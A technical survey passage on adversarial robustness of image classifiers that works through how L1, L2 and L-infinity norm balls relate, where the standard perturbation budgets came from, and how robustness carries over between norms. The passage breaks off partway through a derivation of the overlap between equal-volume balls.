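# Norm balls and perturbation budgets: when robustness in one norm carries over to another

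## Norms, balls and what a guarantee in one norm gives in another

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "ship" or "frog". It is adversarially robust if the label stays correct when someone alters the picture to change the label. Most research on adversarial robustness describes the permitted alterations by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. Three norms are in common use, and a network that withstands small changes measured in one of them is often weak against small changes measured in another. Sometimes training for robustness in one norm makes robustness in another worse.

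### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term *adversarial example* for an image that a classifier gets wrong after a change that people can hardly see. They searched for the change with the smallest Euclidean length that led the classifier to a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. The search succeeded on every sample and every network they tried. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half the digits correctly labelled.

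Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the addition of many small changes. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the picture (one colour channel of one pixel) by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n coordinates shifts by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. A shift of 0.007 per coordinate was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, mislabel a photograph. Mixing such altered pictures into a digit classifier's training data reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

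Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this *adversarial training* its general form:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, x a picture, y its correct label and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The perturbation δ is the change added to the picture, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is an attack, usually found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves the perturbation back into S. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed pictures. If the loss ends up small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can succeed, but the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S. The definition of an adversarial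 example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly includes both the norm and the radius.

### Three ways to measure a change

Write a perturbation as a list of numbers δ₁, …, δ_d, one per coordinate. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. The three norms are:

- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- L2, the Euclidean length: the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d²
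- L-infinity, the largest single change: the maximum of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

For any p ≥ 1, the Lp norm ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p, and the L-infinity norm is its limit as p goes to infinity.

One perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image changes a single coordinate by 0.5, half of that channel's full range. Another changes all 3,072 coordinates by 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

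| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate changed by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every coordinate changed by 0.01 | 30.72 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The two perturbations are nearly equal in L2 (Euclidean) norm, but the second is 61 times as large as the first in L1, and the first is 50 times as large as the second in L-infinity. An attacker with an L-infinity budget (the radius allowed in that norm) of 0.03 can use only the second, and one with an L1 budget of 2 can use only the first. An L2 budget of 0.6 allows both.

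### The balls in the plane and in 3,072 dimensions

The perturbations within a budget form a norm ball. With two coordinates and a radius of 1, the L-infinity ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The L2 ball is a disc that touches the middle of each side of the square. The L1 ball is a diamond inside the disc, with its four tips at those same touching points. The three shapes look fairly similar in two dimensions. The square's corners lie 1.41 from the centre, the diamond's sides come within 0.71 of it, and a diamond of radius 2 contains the whole square.

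The L1 and L-infinity balls differ more as the number of dimensions, d, grows. The L-infinity ball of radius 1 has 2^d corners, each at a Euclidean distance of √d from the centre. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the number of corners has 925 digits and each corner is 55.4 from the centre. The L1 ball of radius 1 has only 2d corners, or 6,144, each at distance 1, and the nearest points on its faces are 1/√d from the centre, about 0.018. An L1 ball needs a radius of 3,072 to contain the L-infinity ball of radius 1. Neither ball contains the other when the L1 radius divided by the L-infinity radius is between 1 and d, so the range is 1 to 2 in the plane and 1 to 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

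### When one ball contains another

Two inequalities give the exact rule. For p less than q, every perturbation satisfies

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q

where 1/q counts as zero for L-infinity. For the left half, rescale δ so that its Lp norm is 1. No coordinate then exceeds 1 in size, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never enlarges it. The sum of |δᵢ|^q is therefore at most the sum of |δᵢ|^p, which is 1. The two sides are equal when a single coordinate changes.

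The right half follows from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, use in the same way. Multiply each |δᵢ|^p by 1 and apply the bound:

Σ|δᵢ|^p ≤ (Σ|δᵢ|^q)^(p/q) · d^(1 − p/q)

Taking the p-th root of both sides gives the result. Equality holds when every coordinate changes by the same amount. The two perturbations in the table are therefore the extreme cases. The first has the same size in all three norms, and the second has an L1 norm 3,072 times its L-infinity norm.

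The containment rule can now be read off. The Lp ball of radius ε_p lies inside the Lq ball of radius ε_q exactly when ε_p ≤ ε_q, because its tips are the first points to stick out. The Lq ball lies inside the Lp ball exactly when ε_p ≥ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q, because the perturbations that change every coordinate equally are the last to fit. Neither ball contains the other in the range between, which is the condition Croce and Hein set for their study:

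ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q

For CIFAR-10, the factor d^(1/p − 1/q) is 55.4 between L1 and L2 and between L2 and L-infinity, and 3,072 between L1 and L-infinity. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.1 in L2 and 2 in L1. The L2 budget lies between 0.0078 and 0.43, the range in which neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other. The L1 budget also lies within the corresponding ranges, which are 0.0078 to 24.1 for L-infinity and 0.1 to 5.5 for L2, so none of the three balls contains another.

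Even then, a guarantee in one norm gives a guarantee in the others at a smaller radius. A network that provably withstands every L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 also withstands every L1 and L2 perturbation of 2/255, because the L1 and L2 balls of that radius fit inside the L-infinity ball. But that radius is a thirteenth of the L2 budget and less than a two-hundredth of the L1 budget. Conversely, a guarantee at an L1 radius of 2 covers L-infinity perturbations up to 2/3,072, about a sixth of one brightness step.

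### Scoring a network in one norm or several

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures that are still classified correctly. This count can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a single weak attack may miss a harmful perturbation, which is why the standard test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Certification gives a lower bound because it counts only pictures proven to have no harmful perturbation in the ball.

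Attacks mostly follow the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each coordinate. A network can look robust only because its gradients mislead the attack, which is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks. Gradient masking can also make robustness appear to transfer from one norm to another, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 coordinates each. They trained a network against L-infinity perturbations of size ε, and its first layer learned to block pixel values that did not exceed ε. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so an L-infinity attack cannot raise them above that threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can, by concentrating its budget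 on a few pixels. But the slope is zero below the threshold, so the gradient does not show an attack which pixels to raise. The network therefore scored well against gradient-based attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that need no gradients, its L2 accuracy was 11.3%.

*Union accuracy* is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly when the attacker can choose any of the balls under study for each picture. It can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it may be well below that. If a network scores 60% in each of two norms, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many pictures fail in both. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies, which is never lower than the true union accuracy and is usually higher.

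### Implication, no implication and conflict

Robustness in one norm can relate to robustness in another in three ways. Under containment, robustness on the larger ball implies robustness on the smaller one, because every perturbation in the smaller ball is also in the larger. Without containment, robustness on one ball does not guarantee robustness on all of the other. In a conflict, increasing robustness in one norm reduces it in the other. Tramèr and Boneh define an extreme form of conflict called mutually exclusive perturbations. In a balanced two-class task with such perturbations, no classifier can get its error, averaged over the two kinds of attack, below 50%, which is the error from always giving the same answer.

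Whether one ball contains another depends only on their radii and the number of coordinates. If one contains the other, a model's robust accuracy on the smaller ball is at least as high as on the larger one. Containment does not rule out conflict, which also depends on the data and the training method. For example, accuracy on unaltered pictures is robust accuracy at radius zero, and adversarial training often lowers it even though the radius-zero ball lies inside every other.

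A network can also be robust in a norm where it has no guarantee. Croce and Hein trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format, and tested them at (0.1, 0.3, 1), where again no ball contains another. Attacks within the L2 budget fooled an ordinary network on 65.8% of pictures. After adversarial training in L-infinity alone, that figure was 17.1%, although the certification method could not prove a single picture safe in L2. This may be because every L2 perturbation that the attack produced on the ordinary network also fell inside the L-infinity ball, even though the L2 ball as a whole does not. For L1 and L-infinity, no perturbation from either attack fell inside the other's ball on any of the four datasets that Croce and Hein used.

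In their results on German traffic signs, at (4/255, 0.2, 3), training for certified L-infinity robustness cut the L-infinity error from 71.1% to 36.1% but raised the L1 error from 60.5% to 87.8%. About 9 points of that rise match a loss of accuracy on unaltered signs, leaving about 18 unexplained. This conflict varied with the training method and dataset. Ordinary L-infinity adversarial training on the same signs raised the L1 error only to 64.0%, and on CIFAR-10 the certified method lowered the L1 error from 61.0% to 51.9%.

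Each of these percentages was measured at one choice of radii, and Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers often choose the radius arbitrarily, which makes norms hard to compare. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L-infinity perturbations at the customary radii (8/255, 0.5, 12). It scored 67.8% in L-infinity, 70.3% in L2 and 10.4% in L1. Its slight advantage in L2 over L-infinity and its low L1 score both depend on those radii, because a larger L2 radius can only lower the L2 score and a smaller L1 radius can only raise the L1 score. Published radii do vary, and *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). Some of the reported tradeoffs between norms may therefore disappear at different but equally defensible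 radii.

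## The standard budgets: where they came from and which balls contain which

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. They come from papers published from 2017 to 2019 that mostly give no reason for them, and nobody derived the three together. Duhme and colleagues describe the choice of radius as often arbitrary and say that researchers typically defend it by looking at examples of attacked images.

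### L-infinity: 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used both numbers in their 2017 paper, training and testing at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The main text doesn't explain either number. They wanted the set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, so that an attacked picture would still look like the original, and they called for better notions of similarity than the L-infinity ball. The only limit they derived is 0.5, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than that can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

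Later work showed that 0.3 is close to the largest budget at which ordinary adversarial training succeeds on MNIST. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the MNIST network at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, with training failing at every budget above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because changes that large are plainly visible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts the limit at about 0.35, above which training no longer reduced the loss on attacked pictures. It proposes different starting weights for larger budgets, so it treats the limit as a weakness of the training procedure. A test at 0.3 suits the method of Mądry and colleagues, though neither finding proves that they picked 0.3 because it was trainable.

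*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) showed how much can depend on the choice of budget. Its classifier learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the picture. One version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Mądry's network beats Binary ABS at a budget of 0.3 but loses to it at 0.35, and neither budget is better justified than the other. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that their network's accuracy drops sharply just above 0.3, the budget used in training. Rounding has no such threshold at 0.3, because it undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pixel that is fully black or fully white, as most MNIST pixels are.

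### L1 and L2: 12 and 0.5

The L1 budget of 12 started as a number of pixels. Schott and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L0, which counts how many pixels change. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) compared their networks with these classifiers. They replaced L0 with L1 and kept the radius of 12 because this makes the attacker strictly stronger. No pixel can change by more than 1, so any change to 12 pixels has an L1 norm of at most 12, while the L1 attacker can also make small changes to many more pixels.

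Maini and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks at (0.03, 0.5, 12) without explaining these budgets. The argument for 12 doesn't carry over to colour images. A CIFAR-10 pixel has three coordinates, so turning it from black to white is a change of 3 in L1, and a budget of 12 allows four such changes. Covering every change to 12 pixels would take an L1 budget of 36. The L-infinity budget of 0.03 is 7.65/255, slightly less than Mądry's. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, used 8/255 with the same L2 and L1 budgets, which they describe as the usual ones.

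Other papers from the time used different budgets. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. On CIFAR-10, they used 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255, or 7.84, in L1. They give no reason for these choices in their main text. Mądry and colleagues had used L2 budgets up to 4.5 on MNIST, and admitted that changes of that size could confuse a person.

A later version of the paper by Maini and colleagues also moved to (0.3, 2, 10) on MNIST. The L2 accuracy they reported for L-infinity training fell from 46.4% at a radius of 1.5 to 13.6% at 2. The second evaluation also included more attacks, but a gradient-free attack used in both evaluations lowered accuracy to 18.2% on its own, so most of the drop probably comes from the larger radius. Maini and colleagues also tuned the training radii. To balance the norms, they trained at an L2 radius of 0.3 for two of their CIFAR-10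 methods but tested at 0.5.

### ImageNet: 4/255, 2 and 255

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the only case where the choice of budgets came with a stated argument. That argument rests partly on difficulty and partly on geometry, and doesn't consider what people can see. Croce and Hein kept the existing L-infinity standard of 4/255. They set the L2 budget at 2 because networks still reached a robust accuracy of around 40% there, although one of the networks they tested had originally been trained at 3. With an L1 budget of 255, the largest L2 ball inside the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls has a radius of almost exactly 2.

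### Which CIFAR-10 balls contain which

Whether one norm ball contains another depends on two kinds of perturbation, one that changes every coordinate equally and one that changes a single coordinate. The numbers for the budgets (8/255, 0.5, 12) are as follows.

At a corner of the L-infinity ball, all 3,072 coordinates change by 8/255, or 0.0314. The corner's L2 norm is 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74, and its L1 norm is 0.0314 × 3,072 = 96.4. To contain the L-infinity ball, an L2 ball would need 3.5 times its usual radius, and an L1 ball would need 8 times. L-infinity robustness at 8/255 guarantees L2 and L1 robustness only up to a radius of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

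An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, changes each one by 0.5/√3,072 = 0.0090, or 2.3/255. Robustness at L2 radius 0.5 therefore guarantees L-infinity robustness up to 2.3/255. Similarly, robustness at L1 radius 12 guarantees L2 robustness up to 12/√3,072 = 0.217 and L-infinity robustness up to 12/3,072 = 0.0039, just under 1/255. The L1 ball would need a radius of at least 27.7 to contain the L2 ball of radius 0.5, and at most 0.5 to fit inside it.

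| A network robust at | is also robust in L-infinity up to | in L2 up to | in L1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.217 | 12 |

Robustness within the budget for one norm guarantees robustness in another norm only up to a radius smaller than that norm's budget, so no ball contains another. Croce and Hein make the same observation about commonly used budgets and point out that the L1 ball would need a radius of 96.4 to contain the L-infinity ball, far more than an L1 budget of 12.

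The balls still overlap. An attacker can change 254 coordinates (8% of the total) by the full 8/255 and stay within the L2 budget, or 382 coordinates (12%) and stay within the L1 budget. Containment is a yes-or-no property, but comparing volumes can address how much of one ball lies outside another.

### What networks do beyond the guarantee

Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, that had been adversarially trained in L-infinity at 8/255. Its scores before they fine-tuned it show how far robustness carries over to other norms by itself. It classified 83.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its robust accuracy was 48.1% in L-infinity, 59.8% in L2 and 7.7% in L1.

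The guarantee for L2 ends at 0.031. At 0.5, sixteen times that radius, the network still withstood attacks on more pictures than it did in L-infinity. In L1 it withstood attacks on only 7.7% of pictures, though an ordinary network that Tramèr and Boneh tested scored 0.0% at the smaller L1 budget of 7.84. Five larger L-infinity-trained networks in the same study by Croce and Hein behaved similarly, with accuracies of 50.9% to 65.6% in L-infinity, 59.4% to 67.2% in L2, and at most 10.8% in L1. The network with the best L-infinity accuracy scored only 8.1% in L1, so getting better in L-infinity had hardly helped there.

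Maini and colleagues, citing a curve in the 2017 paper, report that Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has less than 5% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. That figure looks like an outlier, because their own L-infinity-trained network scored 58.2% at the same radius, in line with all six networks that Croce and Hein measured.

The difference between L2 and L1 plausibly comes from how the attacks distribute their budgets across coordinates. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the picture. The most damaging L2 perturbation is then proportional to the gradient, so it changes every coordinate where the gradient is nonzero. The most damaging L1 perturbation, as Tramèr and Boneh explain, changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope.

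An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 fits inside the L-infinity ball if it is spread equally over 255 or more coordinates, and attacks that follow the gradient often come close to this. An L1 perturbation of 12 would fit if it were spread equally over at least 383 coordinates, but L1 attacks are stronger when they concentrate the change. They can push 12 coordinates across their entire range, changing each by 32 times the maximum used in training.

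Croce and Hein also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch in each norm at the standard budgets and averaged the results over three runs. The table lists these results next to the guarantees, ordered by how much of the tested budget each guarantee covers.

| Trained in | Tested in | Share of tested budget guaranteed | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of networks trained in the tested norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
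| L1 | L2 | 43% | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| L2 | L-infinity | 29% | 27.3% | 48.1% |
| L1 | L-infinity | 12% | 22.1% | 48.1% |
| L-infinity | L2 | 6% | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| L2 | L1 | 4% | 25.3% | 59.5% |
| L-infinity | L1 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 59.5% |

The guarantee ranks five of the six pairs of training and testing norms fairly well. Among these five, networks trained in L1 and tested in L2 do best, with 94% of the specialists' accuracy, and networks trained in L-infinity and tested in L1 do worst, with 11%. The other three fall in order between them. The exception is L-infinity training with L2 testing, which reaches 87% of the specialists' accuracy although the guarantee covers only a sixteenth of the radius. Six pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the figures for all six would change if the radii did.

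Even when the radii stay the same, the geometry doesn't determine the outcome. The L1-trained CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues, with the same L1 and L2 budgets, scored 0.0% in L2, while Croce and Hein's L1-trained networks averaged 64.9%. The guarantee didn't help Maini and colleagues' network because it wasn't robust in L1 to begin with. It withstood the gradient-based L1 attack used in its training on 69.1% of pictures, but a gradient-free attack reduced this to 8.4%, which is the pattern that gradient masking produces. A failed transfer between norms can therefore reflect poor training in the first norm, and a study that reports only the second norm would not reveal this.

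### How the picture's resolution changes the balls

For a fixed L-infinity budget, a corner's L2 norm is proportional to √d and its L1 norm to d, where d is the number of coordinates. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples d, so it doubles a corner's L2 norm and quadruples its L1 norm. In the table, all three budgets stay at their CIFAR-10 values and only the picture size changes.

| Picture | Coordinates | L2 norm of a corner at 8/255 | L1 norm of a corner at 8/255 | L-infinity radius guaranteed by L2 0.5 | L-infinity radius guaranteed by L1 12 |
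|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey (MNIST) | 784 | 0.88 | 24.6 | 4.6/255 | 3.9/255 |
| 32 × 32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 2.3/255 | 1.0/255 |
| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 3.48 | 386 | 1.2/255 | 0.25/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour (usual for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 12.2 | 4,722 | 0.33/255 | 0.02/255 |

At ImageNet's usual size, robustness within an L1 budget of 12 would guarantee resistance to L-infinity changes of only a fiftieth of a brightness step. Robustness within an L-infinity budget of 0.031 guarantees resistance to L2 and L1 changes of up to 0.031 at any resolution, because the whole L2 or L1 change can fall on a single coordinate.

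A fixed L2 or L1 budget therefore becomes stricter as resolution increases. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image and its perturbation by turning each pixel into a 2×2 block of identical pixels, the result looks the same, only bigger. The perturbation's L-infinity norm doesn't change, but its L2 norm doubles and its L1 norm quadruples. To keep permitting the same visible changes, the L2 budget must grow in proportion to √d and the L1 budget in proportion to d.

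Dividing each budget by the corresponding norm of an L-infinity corner removes this effect and makes the three datasets comparable.

| Dataset | Budget triple | L2 budget as a share of the corner's L2 norm | L1 budget as a share of the corner's L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | (0.3, 1.5, 12) | 18% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | (8/255, 0.5, 12) | 29% | 12% |
| ImageNet | (4/255, 2, 255) | 33% | 11% |

The ImageNet triple is close to a rescaled CIFAR-10 triple. Halving the CIFAR-10 budgets and adjusting them for 49 times as many coordinates gives (4/255, 1.75, 294). MNIST doesn't fit this pattern. Relative to the L-infinity budget and adjusted for the number of coordinates, its L1 budget is less than half as large as CIFAR-10's, because Maini and colleagues kept the L1 budget at 12 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 while the number of coordinates rose fourfold and the L-infinity budget fell to a tenth.

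Applying MNIST's proportions to CIFAR-10 would give budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.31 in L2 and 4.9 in L1, which are as defensible as the usual ones. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 scored 7.7% in L1 at a budget of 12. That score could only go up at 4.9, but we would have to measure it to know by how much.

If these proportions determined how robustness carries over, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should give similar results. They do in L1, where none of the four L-infinity-trained ImageNet networks that Croce and Hein tested scored above 3.1%. In L2, the results differed by type of network. Two versions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, scored 17.7% and 15.6%, well below their L-infinity scores of 29.8% and 36.7%. Two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, scored 40.1% and 45.3%, above their L-infinity scores of 35.6% and 41.7%.

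The ResNet-50 with 36.7% in L-infinity and the transformer with 35.6% came from the same research group. At the same radii and on the same data, they are almost equally robust in L-infinity but differ by 24.5 points in L2. Norm-ball calculations cannot explain that gap, because the balls are the same for both models.

### The leaderboards in 2026

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack at the conventional budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench's lists as of July 2026. Each of the four lists uses a single norm, and none uses L1.

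| Dataset | Budget | Networks | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) | L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that modifies a network's internal features after training, and the lists contain nothing newer than 2024. The best CIFAR-10 score in L-infinity has risen from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, even though the budget is unchanged and the attacks are stronger. A fixed budget makes that progress measurable, but it also means that a network can lead every list even if no one has tested it in L1, the norm in which L-infinity-trained networks do worst.

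Bunzel describes L2 perturbations of 0.5 as a weaker threat than L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Consistent with this, networks trained against the L2 perturbations lose an average of 3.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, while those trained against the L-infinity perturbations lose 7.6. But neither ball contains the other, so the L2 threat is weaker only in the sense that networks are easier to defend against it at this radius.

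## Matching the balls by volume

Under the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, the L2 ball of radius 0.5 is about 10^700 times smaller in volume than the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and the L1 ball of radius 12 is about 10^1450 times smaller. One way to make budgets comparable is to choose radii that give every ball the same volume, so that the attacker has an equally large set of perturbations under each norm. This rule is simple and needs no data, but in high dimensions, balls of equal volume barely overlap, and volume is a poor guide to where attacks succeed.

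### The case for equal volumes

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed the rule in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* while discussing how to choose between the L2 and L-infinity norms. They consider a budget valid only if a person would still give the picture the same label after any change it allows. Ian Goodfellow had compared the two norms by this standard on MNIST. An L2 ball of radius 3.96 is too large because it can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. He divided 3.96 by √784 to get an L-infinity radius of 0.141, found that the earlier attempts to change the digit no longer worked within this ball, and concluded that L-infinity was the better norm.

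Fawzi and colleagues objected that the L-infinity ball in this comparison lies inside the L2 ball and fills a share of it that shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, d. The L2 ball was therefore bound to contain more pictures whose true label had changed. Giving both balls the same radius would be unfair in the opposite direction, because the L2 ball would then lie inside the L-infinity ball. As a compromise, they give the balls equal volume. In high dimensions, this makes the L2 radius about 0.48 × √d times the L-infinity radius, so an L2 radius of 3.96 corresponds to an L-infinity radius of about 0.3.

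They didn't expect the rule to settle which norm is better. They still thought L-infinity was probably better on MNIST, since the pixels are nearly all black or white. As a counterexample, they drew a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella in such similar greys that no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two pictures. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.11 is therefore large enough to change one picture into another, while the L2 ball of equal volume is not.

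In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) chose budgets for CIFAR-10 that give the L-infinity and L2 balls equal volume. They paired an L-infinity budget of 0.03 with an L2 budget of 0.8, and used 0.031 and 0.83 in their experiments. They also describe 0.03 and 0.8 as the largest values that keep perturbations invisible. The L2 budget of 0.83 is two-thirds larger than the usual 0.5.

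### Volumes and the budgets they imply

The volumes of the three balls in d dimensions are:

- L-infinity: (2ε∞)^d
- L2: π^(d/2) · ε2^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)
- L1: (2ε1)^d / d!

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions: Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. All three are cases of one formula, which Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in ℓ_p^n-balls*, use for every p:

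volume = (2 · Γ(1 + 1/p) · ε)^d / Γ(1 + d/p)

Setting the L2 and L1 volumes equal to the L-infinity volume and taking d-th roots gives the matching budgets. The approximations hold for large d.

ε2 = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · ε∞ ≈ √(2d/(πe)) · ε∞

ε1 = (d!)^(1/d) · ε∞ ≈ (d/e) · ε∞

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Equal-volume L2 budget | Usual L2 budget | Equal-volume L1 budget | Usual L1 budget |
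|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 4.09 | 1.5 or 2 | 87 | 12 or 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 35.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2.95 | 2 | 869 | 255 |

Matching by volume raises every L2 and L1 budget. On MNIST it gives an L2 budget of 4.09, but a perturbation of 3.96 can already turn a 3 into a 7, so a classifier that kept its label throughout the ball would sometimes be wrong. On CIFAR-10 it almost triples the L1 budget, so the L-infinity-trained network that scored 7.7% in L1 at a radius of 12 could not score higher at the new budget.

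### Why equal-volume balls hardly overlap

In the plane, a disc and a square with the same center and area mostly overlap. But Araujo and colleagues proved, by comparing two lengths, that the fraction of volume shared by equal-volume L2 and L-infinity balls approaches zero as the dimension d grows.

The L-infinity ball of radius 1 in d dimensions is the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1. The coordinates of a random point in this cube are independent and uniform on that interval. Each squared coordinate has mean 1/3, so the squared length of the point averages d/3. Each squared coordinate has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, so the squared length has standard deviation √(4d/45). As d grows, this deviation becomes small compared with d, and nearly all random points have a squared length close to d/3.

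The L2 ball with the same volume as the cube has a squared radius of about 2d/(πe), or 0.234d. A random point of the cube almost always lies outside this ball. On CIFAR-10, the squared length of such a point averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 16.5, while the ball's squared radius is 722, more than 18 standard deviations below the average.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded terms strays from its mean, turns this gap into a limit on the overlap. Araujo and colleagues print it in a slightly weakened form:

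share of the cube inside the L2 ball ≤ exp(−(2/(πe) − 1/3)² · d + o(d))

The term o(d) stands for corrections that grow more slowly than d. Since the number multiplying d is negative, the bound goes to zero.

Gideon Schechtman and Michael Schmuckenschläger had already proved a more general result, which Kabluchko and colleagues derive again. It concerns two balls with different p, both scaled to volume 1, with the second then enlarged by a factor t. As d grows, the share of the first ball inside the second tends to 0 if t is below a certain threshold, to 1 if t is above it, and to one half if t equals it. For a cube inside an L2 ball, the threshold is 1.19. At equal volume, t is 1, so the share tends to 0, but making the L2 radius a fifth larger would put nearly the whole cube inside for large d.

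For the CIFAR-10 cube of radius 8/255, the share of its volume inside the L2 ball rises abruptly, from about 4% at an L2 radius of 0.99 to about 98% at 1.02.

*Large deviations and the asymptotic geometry of Lorentz balls* (2026) extends the threshold to Lorentz norms, a wider family that weights coordinates by their rank in size. It also shows briefly that the threshold is never below 1. If t is less than 1, the second ball's volume, t^d, goes to zero as d grows, so it cannot cover most of the first. Balls of equal volume (t = 1) are therefore never above the threshold, where the second ball would cover most of the first.

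### The published overlaps are too small

For three datasets, Araujo and colleagues list bounds far smaller than their formula gives. The last column below is a direct estimate of the true overlap.

| Dataset | Published bound | Bound from the printed formula | Estimated true overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^-144 | 10^-3 | 10^-21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10^-578 | 10^-13 | 10^-81 |
| ImageNet | 10^-28,946 | 10^-642 | 10^-3,957 |

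The estimate uses a standard method for rare events. Let a be the squared radius of the L2 ball divided by d, which is 0.2349 for CIFAR-10. For any positive s, the overlap is at most

[ e^(sa) · ∫₀¹ e^(−sx²) dx ]^d

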